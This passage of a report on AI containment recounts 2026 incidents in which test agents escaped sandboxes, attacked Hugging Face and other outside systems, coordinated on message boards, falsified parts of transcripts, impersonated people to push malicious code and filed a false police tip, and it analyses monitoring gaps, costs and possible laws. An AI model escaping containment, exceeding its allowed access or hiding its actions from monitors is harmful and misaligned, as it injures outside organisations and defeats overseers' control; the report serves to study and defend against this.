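According to OpenAI's technical report, the package service became the agents' main way out in July, through flaws that were unknown at the time. OpenAI's controls on direct outbound connections held better. On 9 July they blocked an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. The agent then got out through the package service. A safety case written that week could have contained accurate evidence that direct connections were blocked and still wrongly concluded that the agents were contained.

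More testing of the package service would make the assumption more plausible, but the developer can also rewrite the case so that it doesn't depend on that assumption. The second part would then read: "An agent has no path to the internet even if it fully controls every service it can reach." This claim is harder to satisfy because the package service would have to lose its own outside connection, with staff loading the packages into it, and the red team would have to start with full control of the service. But the claim would still hold if someone found a new flaw in the service's software, which is what defeated the weaker version.

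The fourth part has its own weak point, the step from alert to decision. On 27 June, before the breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test whose agents were misusing the package service, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Evidence that the detector works would have been correct here, but the case also needs evidence about what staff do with an alert when the activity resembles the task they set, so drills should include some ambiguous alerts.

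Red-teaming supports the third part of the case only for a limited time, because training is meant to produce a model more capable than the best available tester, which is usually the latest finished model or an early version of the one in training. A developer could account for this in the case by setting points at which training pauses until the current version of the model has joined the red team. The developer could also require a new review whenever the network settings change or an alert remains unexplained.

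## The containment failures of 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AISI disclosed that AI agents in their tests had acted on real outside systems without authorisation. The incidents became public out of order. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, and Anthropic then searched its own records and found cases from as early as April.

Most of these agents were doing "capture the flag" exercises, a common kind of cybersecurity test. The tester hides secret data, the flag, on a target machine, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Since the agent's task is to attack computers, the barriers around it determine whose computers it can attack. Testers usually switch off the classifiers that block dangerous requests in public products, to learn what the model could do without them.

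### The test behind the Hugging Face breach

The July breach began in ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI ran two models on it, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal-only research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the breach to the research model.

Both models ran with reduced safeguards. Their classifiers were off, and they received short, generic instructions instead of the fuller ones that tell OpenAI's coding product to stay within bounds. When OpenAI later ran the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Testers have a good reason to switch off classifiers when measuring a model's full cyber skill, but less reason to leave out an instruction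 to stay inside the test, because such an instruction probably hides little of that skill.

OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. It assumed that they could use the package service only to install software. But flaws in the service let agents reach the internet, and agents could also use it to leave messages for one another.

OpenAI had several warnings before the breach. The dates below are in UTC.

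| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Began leaving one another messages, then reached the internet through the package service | An internal team saw some of both in late May |
| 26 June to 4 July | Took administrator control of the package service and overloaded it until it failed | Staff investigated an alert on 27 June and let the test continue |
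| 5 to 7 July | Lost their access when OpenAI took the service offline | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the service and restarted cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | No response until 19 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No response until 19 July |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
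| 20 to 21 July | | Connected its agents with the breach, told Hugging Face and announced it publicly |

The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Their repairs blocked the flaw that agents had used to gain administrator control, and rebuilding the service incidentally erased the messages. But the new service was still connected to the outside and still served many agents at once. Agents were back on the internet less than two days after it came online.

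### The breach and its discovery

Three outside researchers went to OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent AI evaluator, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The figures are approximate because the researchers' data left out a small part of the activity and because they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes.

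Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the effort in the agents' attack on Hugging Face went into finding out how the automated grader worked. OpenAI's first statement on the breach (2026) had described them as looking for test solutions. The agents could already produce the flags by cheating, but they assumed in their reasoning that the grader would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

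Some agents refused to take part, writing in their reasoning that the activity was unethical or outside their task, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. This did little to protect Hugging Face, because hundreds of others carried on. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, then ran it after another agent posted "GO" on the board. With so many copies of a model running, a containment plan that relies on the model refusing to attack works only if nearly all of them refuse.

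The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one server process to having high-level access across several groups of machines. They also obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging platform and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI's technical report states that its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

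Published counts of the other services involved differ because they measure different things. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI counted four accounts, on four services besides Hugging Face, that agents had entered using login details that were already public. The technical report, published a month later, covers only the services that agents exploited, which were Hugging Face "and one other service". It doesn't name the other service there, but the only one that fits its detailed account is an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised.

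The agents also stored files in a user's account at a company that the technical report calls Organization 1. OpenAI found no sign of damage there beyond the use of the account. The best count is two exploited services, Hugging Face and the application on Modal, plus the misused account. The July count was higher because it included two accounts that agents had only read.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. Its security team stopped the activity, and the company disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether any OpenAI data had been affected. Activity inside OpenAI's own network triggered the alert of 19 July. By then, the agents had had internet access for eleven and a half days since the rebuild. OpenAI linked this activity to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials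 among the agents' files.

Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords, from one of OpenAI's cloud systems.

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and these might have caught the agents earlier. They covered many frontier training runs and most internal coding work, but OpenAI had not switched them on for the ExploitGym runs. It estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, since OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve how its monitoring recognises this kind of behaviour. To prevent the breach, staff would also have had to stop the tests, which they chose not to do on 27 June.

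After the discovery, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and removed the package service from its research sandboxes. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused some frontier training and began the redesign that led to the offline environment.

### Two smaller OpenAI incidents

OpenAI disclosed another escape on 20 July, the day before it announced the Hugging Face breach. A long-running model was working on a public contest to train a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on Slack, but the contest's guidelines suggested submitting them to a public code repository. According to the Polish technology site CentrumXP, the model followed the guidelines and spent about an hour finding a gap in its sandbox so it could submit them there. The harm was slight, but the case shows that an agent may work against a barrier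 just because its instructions conflict.

The second incident took longer to become public. In June, OpenAI agents used a public German wiki to exchange messages, some of them about getting around sandbox restrictions. The wiki's administrator was deleting the pages by 19 June. Outside researchers traced the activity to OpenAI, and the company later acknowledged it as misalignment, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI kept the incident quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face breach, and that it is now working on rules for disclosing such cases.

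### Evaluations run with Irregular

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have used Irregular, a security company, to run some of their cybersecurity tests. In the summer of 2026, all three disclosed that models had reached the internet from Irregular's test environments, which were supposed to be isolated.

Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have obtained internet access. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and identified three incidents the next. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that each prompt told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding with the company Irregular. Neither company had checked every possible internet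 path before the tests began.

Each incident involved a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs the model attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four its reasoning eventually recognised the system as real, but it did not stop.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
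- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents went unnoticed from April until 24 July. Anthropic told Irregular and contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. It managed to reach two of the three, and neither had detected the intrusion.

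Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since its models went through an open connection while OpenAI's had to exploit a new flaw. This fairly describes how Anthropic's models reached the internet, but it fits less well with what Opus 4.7 did afterwards. Mythos 5 also correctly reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that only its newest model stopped, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases are weak evidence of a trend.

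After these discoveries, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its in-house tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It then built a classifier that blocks an agent's action, ends the task and alerts a person if the agent appears to be trying to escape or has unexpectedly reached the internet. Anthropic reports that a review of its internal evaluations found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none of these cases compromised outside systems.

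A later, wider search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four incidents. All four happened in environments built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar case on 29 July. According to OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026), a fictional target's name again matched a real website. The model broke into the site through a basic flaw, then found credentials and used them to operate it. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data. It paused the evaluations and added safeguards to the environment.

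Meta disclosed its case in early August. In a statement quoted by Shepparton News, an Australian newspaper, it said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, was also doing a capture-the-flag exercise. An entry in the OECD's AI incident database, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), adds that the model modified the other company's systems, but an AI system wrote that summary. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter questioning Meta's sandboxing, its real-time detection of unusual activity and its process for approving reduced safeguards.

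Irregular responded that testing environments need more careful control as models improve, and that the incidents show why rigorous testing is necessary. It promised a white paper, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*. The tests showed how models behave when they come across real systems, but the affected companies had not agreed to take part.

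Several developers used the same contractor, so one kind of mistake affected all of them. Even if a developer reviews its own clusters thoroughly, its model can still reach the internet from a cluster that someone else runs.

### The AI Security Institute's test

AISI was comparing two simulated networks in which agents had to find protected data. It had connected the agents to the internet on purpose, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off.

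The intended boundary therefore had two parts. A virtual machine separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and it held. The second part depended on the agents attacking only the simulated network. OpenAI notes that the prompt identified that network and listed some out-of-scope systems, but did not explain how agents could use the open internet.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions that agents took on the live internet, spread across 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. About one in five of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included such an action, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, which makes the comparison less clear. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used material it had left behind.

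In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. A maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

The activity began on 25 July and continued until the 28th, when AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The team detected this through general security monitoring, since AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. They later worked with GitHub, the code-hosting platform where much of the activity took place, to remove what the agents had left and notify the users involved.

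AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Faulty prompts also led the agent to treat some tasks as unsolvable within the rules. These tasks resemble the impossible ones in ExploitGym, but the faulty prompts can't fully explain the failures, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

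AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised software supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Evaluators therefore can't assume that newer models will stay within their task more reliably.

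### OpenAI's training run of 20 September

The next failure came after OpenAI had upgraded its defences following the Hugging Face attack. On 20 September, an internal research model reached the internet from a restricted training environment meant to block such access. The model found a gap in the network traffic filters, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI had assumed that its new filters covered every outbound route. Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades had been insufficient.

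Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring caught the access far sooner than in July, but the run continued for hours because the automatic shutdown failed. That failure helps explain why OpenAI put so much work into Control Room.

The press accounts focus on the access and the failed shutdown, with little about harm to outsiders. OpenAI then again paused training of its most capable models.

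### Anthropic's October review

On 9 October Anthropic published a broader review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The earlier review had looked for models that reached the internet when they should have had no access. This one also covered cases where Claude had legitimate access and used it in ways nobody intended.

Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

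In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released the year before, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Haiku 4.5 was among the weaker models in SandboxEscapeBench, but even a small model can fill in a web form, and a model with live access can do harm without any skill at escaping.

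### Three causes, and what an air gap would have changed

Each of the main incidents had one of three causes: somebody misconfigured the isolation, a link that the design permitted proved unsafe, or the testers granted internet access on purpose.

| Cause | Incident | Assumption that proved false | Time to detection | Would a stricter air gap have stopped the outside access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
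| Misconfigured isolation | Anthropic's tests with Irregular | The test environment had no internet connection | Roughly three months or more for the earliest case | Yes, at Irregular's end |
| Misconfigured isolation | OpenAI's and Meta's tests with Irregular | The same | Unclear | Yes, at Irregular's end |
| Misconfigured isolation | OpenAI's training run of 20 September | The filters covered every outbound route | 15 minutes, then about 2.5 hours to stop | Yes |
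| Unsafe permitted link | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents could use the package service only to install software | Eleven and a half days after the rebuild | Yes, if staff had loaded the packages by hand |
| Access granted on purpose | AISI's test | Agents would use the internet only to get tools | Up to three days | Yes, but AISI would have had to redesign the test |
| Access granted on purpose | Anthropic's October cases | Claude would respect restrictions on the sites it used | About two months in the Philadelphia case | Yes for evaluations, but not for work that needs the live web |

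The training run of 20 September is the hardest to classify. It belongs with the misconfigurations because OpenAI had meant to block the route the model used. But the gap in the filter could also be called an unsafe permitted link, since a filter is necessary only where some traffic may pass.

An air gap would have prevented nearly all the outside harm, since every incident involved the internet. In the Irregular cases, Anthropic and OpenAI believed the environment was already isolated, so a stricter written policy would have changed nothing unless someone had tested the connection. A physical air gap would have made that test easier, because an inspector can find a cable or a wireless card more reliably than one wrong setting among thousands.

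The isolation at OpenAI in July mostly worked as designed, but the design was flawed. Removing the package service's outside connection would have protected Hugging Face. It would also have partly protected OpenAI's own research cluster, since the agents used some outside material when they attacked it. It would not have stopped the agents from leaving one another messages, because they did that inside OpenAI's network.

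AISI and Anthropic had deliberately given their agents internet access, so there was no network barrier to repair. An air gap would have meant giving up that access and supplying tools and web pages in advance. This looks like a modest loss for capture-the-flag tests, because their targets are simulated, but it would be a larger one for a test of how a model behaves on live websites.

### How much outsiders have confirmed

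The Hugging Face breach has the most support from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face detected it independently, and the credentials OpenAI found matched ones Hugging Face already knew had been stolen. The numbers of agents and messages come from Wijk and colleagues, who worked from records OpenAI supplied and did not check OpenAI's report. OpenAI's account is the source for the events of May and June, the missed warnings and the estimate of what the monitors would have caught. OpenAI's outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings.

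Even the original records are not fully reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records. Babcock and colleagues listed truthful logs among their requirements for a container in 2016, and investigators depend on such logs when the agents produced most of the evidence.

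The claim that the July breach left customer data untouched also comes only from OpenAI, and it does not cover everything the company's agents did in 2026. In September, Fortune carried a report that OpenAI agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

The public depends on Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Irregular for information about the Irregular cases, and all four have an interest in how blame is divided. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing an independent review with METR and would publish one lightly redacted transcript. AISI is a government body, but it was reporting on its own mistake. It also planned a METR review, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. The account of 20 September comes from OpenAI. The October findings come mainly from Anthropic, apart from what the Philadelphia police said about the false tip.

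## What containment costs

Containment requires engineers to build isolated environments and move existing work into them, and monitoring uses computing power. All of this delays research and releases. A contained model, or a test in a closed environment, may also be less useful. OpenAI is the best source on these burdens because it stopped so much work in 2026, but it has mostly disclosed durations and percentages, not dollar amounts.

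| Cost | What OpenAI disclosed in 2026 | What a price would also depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering and migration | Substantial engineering work; many research workloads stopped until engineers had moved them | Staff time, and the value of the stopped research |
| Computing | Monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference it covers | The size of the inference bill |
| Delay | A two-week pause in reinforcement learning; the largest run on hold until 28 August; an 11-day pause from 20 September to 1 October | The cost of idle machines, and income lost through later releases |
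| Lost usefulness | Some legitimate tasks slowed or stopped; no live web in frontier training | How often tasks stop, and how much worse the models become |

### Engineering and migration

In August, OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its staff had to check workloads one by one, so the expense and delay depended on the variety of its work as well as the number of its machines. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first, so other research waited longer.

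As a rough illustration, a migration that takes 100 engineers three months would cost $25 million if each engineer costs $1 million a year in pay and overheads. This does not count the research that stopped during the migration.

Engineers have to keep testing the boundary indefinitely, and the safety documentation that OpenAI proposed in September would take staff time for every frontier run. OpenAI also lost a research tool, though not a product, when it deactivated and encrypted the internal model involved in the July breach.

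*OpenAI odstřihla trénink AI od internetu* (Kurfürst, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that people at AI labs had until recently described cutting development off from the internet as almost unfeasible. OpenAI did it for frontier training about three months after the breach, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the policy was still in place in mid-November. OpenAI, one of the richest AI companies, could evidently bear the cost, but a smaller developer might find the same engineering work much harder to afford.

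### The price of an air-gapped data centre

OpenAI's offline environment still has outside links. A full air gap at RAND's top security level, SL5, would cost more, but there seems to be no reliable public estimate of how much more. RAND warned in 2024 that if AI advanced rapidly, adequate security would require much more investment than developers were on track to make.

The building would be one large expense. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* proposes fortress-like data centres modelled on SCIFs, the guarded rooms for secret documents. SCIFs tend to have thick concrete walls and are sometimes underground. Every 1% that these measures added to the price of a $100 billion data centre would cost $1 billion.

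Time may be as scarce as money. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* focuses on requirements that developers must plan years in advance, such as construction and hardware. Chip makers need years to develop new security features, so a developer has to approach them while they are still designing the chip. The task force behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. This plan requires developers to pay early for protection they may never use, but if they wait until a model clearly needs SL5, they may have to stop work for years.

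A site that only runs finished models is easier to build. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that developers could build one now with proven technology. But it would have limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. These restrictions could matter more to most commercial customers than the cost of construction.

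### Computing

OpenAI's 20% figure is a share of the inference that the company monitors, not of its whole computing budget, and varies substantially between workloads. Storing data or calculating new weights doesn't add to the figure.

A hypothetical lab spends $100 million a month on inference, 40% of it on agents with tools. If monitoring costs 20% of the inference spending it covers, monitoring only those agents would cost $8 million a month, or $96 million a year. Monitoring all inference at the same rate would cost $20 million a month, though models without tools might be cheaper to monitor because they have no tool actions to examine.

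This assumes that the lab can get more machines. If it can't, monitoring has to use some of the agents' machines. About $6.7 million of the $40 million of capacity would then go to monitoring and $33.3 million to the agents, which would do a sixth less work.

OpenAI also monitors customers' use of Astra for unauthorised actions, so the burden extends beyond research. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, suggested after the August announcement that OpenAI might have to raise its prices in the long term.

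### Delay

The $8 million a month for monitoring doesn't include the cost of idle hardware. Suppose the same lab pays $200 million a month for training hardware, and a quarter of it sits idle during a two-week pause. The lab then wastes about $23 million, nearly as much as three months of monitoring.

OpenAI's own loss is harder to estimate because it didn't pause all its work. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. Some of the idle hardware may have gone to those projects. Forlini also describes the pause as OpenAI's first in response to safety concerns.

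OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August but kept holding back some smaller experimental runs, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If the pause in the largest run began after OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, it lasted at most 39 days.

The next interruption came within weeks, when OpenAI stopped one training run after a model reached the internet on 20 September. It later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). That presumably stopped the largest run again. The pause lasted 11 days for the run involved in the incident and less for work halted later. Frontier training was under way again by 24 October, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

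The delay also affected a product. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was slowing Astra's release, and launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Franzen (2026) in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the original timing was unclear, so the 27 days between those dates don't measure the delay. OpenAI also spent part of that period on protections against customer misuse, which it would have needed even with a perfectly isolated research cluster.

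A delay sets a developer back more if its competitors keep going. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of models too powerful for it to control, but rolled back that commitment in February 2026. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI therefore had little reason to expect Anthropic, its main rival, to wait.

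### Lost usefulness

OpenAI warned before Astra's launch that its safeguards would sometimes slow, pause or stop customers' legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If the misalignment monitor interrupts a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops.

False alarms affect long tasks most because the monitor has more chances to make a mistake. For example, if a monitor has a 1% chance each hour of wrongly stopping a harmless agent, the chance of an interruption is 1% for a one-hour task and about 21% for a 24-hour task. OpenAI mentions agents that run for an extended period among the cases where false alarms may occur.

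Offline training, reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026), has a less visible drawback. A live shop may ask for a login or turn away automated visitors, and a model that has practised only on copies of websites may be less prepared for this. This matters commercially because OpenAI sells its models partly on their ability to operate websites. Its launch materials called Astra the world's best model for using a computer, but that is weak evidence about the effects of offline training because Astra came out seven weeks before OpenAI announced the new environment.

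It is unclear how much models lose by training without live web access. The cleanest experiment would be to train two copies of a model, one with live access and one without, and compare them on live websites, but OpenAI's current rule forbids training the copy with access. A developer can still collect examples of released models failing on live sites and recreate those situations in its imitation websites. This should shrink the gap, but the imitations will always lag behind the sites they copy.

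### Should test environments have internet access?

Containment can also make tests less realistic, with more serious consequences. A human attacker can look up documentation, download tools and try stolen passwords on live services. A model that fails a test because containment prevented it from doing these things may look less dangerous than it is, and its developer may then release it with too few safeguards.

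In August 2026, after models had reached real organisations from supposedly closed tests, security specialists debated whether test sandboxes should have controlled internet access. TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) notes that this would reverse a generation of practice, since researchers isolate sandboxes to stop malware from doing damage outside. Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, argued that testers can measure a model's abilities only under conditions as close as possible to the real threat. Irregular has an interest in the answer, because its own misconfigurations had let models onto the internet. Federico Charosky, founder of the Scottish security firm Quorum Cyber, argued that models were already being tested on the internet, intentionally or not.

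Other specialists had drawn the opposite lesson a few weeks earlier in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026), an article in the trade publication CRN. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, said that agents will look for weaknesses in each layer of containment and that a true air gap is no longer optional. Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl considered stronger isolation part of a developer's responsibility to the public. Both sides have commercial interests. For example, Chris Konrad of World Wide Technology, also quoted there, recommended a secure place for such tests, and his company offers one.

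Lahav's argument is good for some tests. If a developer wants to know whether an agent would deceive strangers online, simulated strangers may not be convincing enough. But many tests of hacking skill lose little when run in isolation. OpenAI's experts found that Astra could break through a hardened browser and take control of the computer underneath, and testers can install a browser and an operating system on their own machines.

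Closed tests can also reveal some of what a model is inclined to do. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI surrounded the hardest ExploitGym tasks with honeypots, decoy systems that a model might attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but it predicts behaviour outside the test only if the model acts the same way when it believes the systems are real.

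Charosky's argument is weaker because accidental exposure in the past doesn't make deliberate exposure safe. AISI enabled live access for realism in its July test, which led to unauthorised actions on real services. Nobody can reliably count the people harmed so far, either. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told TNW that there may be victims nobody knows about.

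Isolation looks like the better default for most cybersecurity tests. Live access is easier to justify when the test is specifically about live behaviour, the systems' owners have agreed, and the testers can block an action before it takes effect. Anthropic and OpenAI moved towards isolation in October.

### The cost of restricting customers

Restricting who may use a finished model could be much more expensive than isolating a research cluster, because isolation doesn't stop a company from selling its models. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Willison (2026), the AI policy writer Dean Ball argues that a developer recovers a significant fraction of a frontier model's enormous cost in the few months after release, while the model is broadly available. Competitors then catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay in broad release shortens that period.

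Suppose a model earns $3 billion above its running costs in the 26 weeks before competitors catch up. If earnings are even, that is about $115 million a week, so a four-week delay costs about $460 million, far more than the $8 million a month the illustrative lab spends on monitoring.

The estimate depends on whether the delay shortens the profitable period or only postpones it. If a rival will release an equally good model on a fixed date, the developer never recovers the four weeks of earnings. If the rival has to delay as well, both companies may earn most of the money later. This gives developers a commercial reason to prefer coordinated delays. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in August for tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries.

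Ball also argues that investors are building data centres on the assumption that American AI companies can sell to the whole world. He writes that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve 100 companies that the US government approves. This is a strong objection to permanently restricting frontier models, but a weaker one to a short preview for selected partners, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both used.

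The objection may also weaken as developers use their own models more internally. According to the SL5 draft, once AI can automate AI research, a frontier model's value will come increasingly from internal research and less from serving customers. A company in that position could keep its best model to itself at a lower cost, but it would still need income to pay for the next one.

Breaches cost money too. Experts consulted by Fortune estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate the July breach. That would pay for roughly two weeks to two months of monitoring at the illustrative lab, so avoiding such an investigation wouldn't by itself justify the cost of monitoring. But the estimate leaves out staff time, outside advisers and the research that stopped afterwards. That stoppage is at least partly attributable to the breach, since OpenAI might have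 avoided much of it by isolating its agents properly beforehand.

Using the illustrative figures, the lab would spend $121 million in its first year, with $25 million going to engineering and $96 million to monitoring. If a serious breach would delay a major release by four weeks and cost $460 million, the lab would break even by lowering the chance of such a breach that year by about 26 percentage points. A developer that thinks breaches are rare might not spend the money on these grounds alone.

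The calculation leaves out lost trust, which is hard to price. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that keeping a close watch on agents' records is "101 of agent monitoring", a damaging judgement on OpenAI. The calculation also leaves out other people's losses. Hugging Face, for example, had to investigate and repair its systems. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to spend too little on containment.

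## Requiring containment by law and checking it from outside

Governments could require containment if developers would otherwise spend too little on it. So far, the main laws on frontier AI, in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, mostly require plans, risk assessments and incident reports. None explicitly requires developers to keep a model off outside networks.

### What a containment rule would have to specify

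A legislature would first have to decide which models the rule covers. The usual test is the amount of computing power used in training, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The three state laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Under the EU's AI Act, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, stricter duties apply above 10²⁵ operations or when the European Commission designates a model. A computing threshold could miss a small model like Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the Philadelphia police a false tip using only a web form. The Commission advises that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designating it, and these are more relevant to containment than computing power is.

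The rule should also apply from when a developer first lets a model run code or use tools, which may be early in reinforcement learning. If it applied only from release, it would never have covered the research model behind most of the July breach, because OpenAI didn't intend to sell that model.

The hardest term to define is "external connection". In July, OpenAI's sandboxes would have complied with a ban on direct internet access, because the agents got out indirectly, through the package service. The definition has to include indirect routes, as Lampson's rule of transitivity did in 1973. It also has to cover contractors' machines, or it would miss the tests that Irregular ran. Nannini and colleagues advise companies that sell agents to begin with an exhaustive inventory of each agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems. Their advice is about product regulation, but an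 inspector could use the inventory as a list of links to test.

Some exceptions are unavoidable, since clusters need links for logs and some tests need live websites. If developers grant their own exceptions, they may keep them too long, as AISI did when it left internet access open for stronger models. A regulator would be more independent, but it would need engineers who understand each cluster, and research would have to wait for their answers. One compromise is to let the developer open a link if it records the reason and an expiry date, and to let the regulator close it.

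Finally, the rule has to define which breaches must be reported. If it covers only breaches that cause serious harm, the regulator won't hear about the near misses that come first, such as the agents' first connections to the internet in May.

A rule that settled these points might read:

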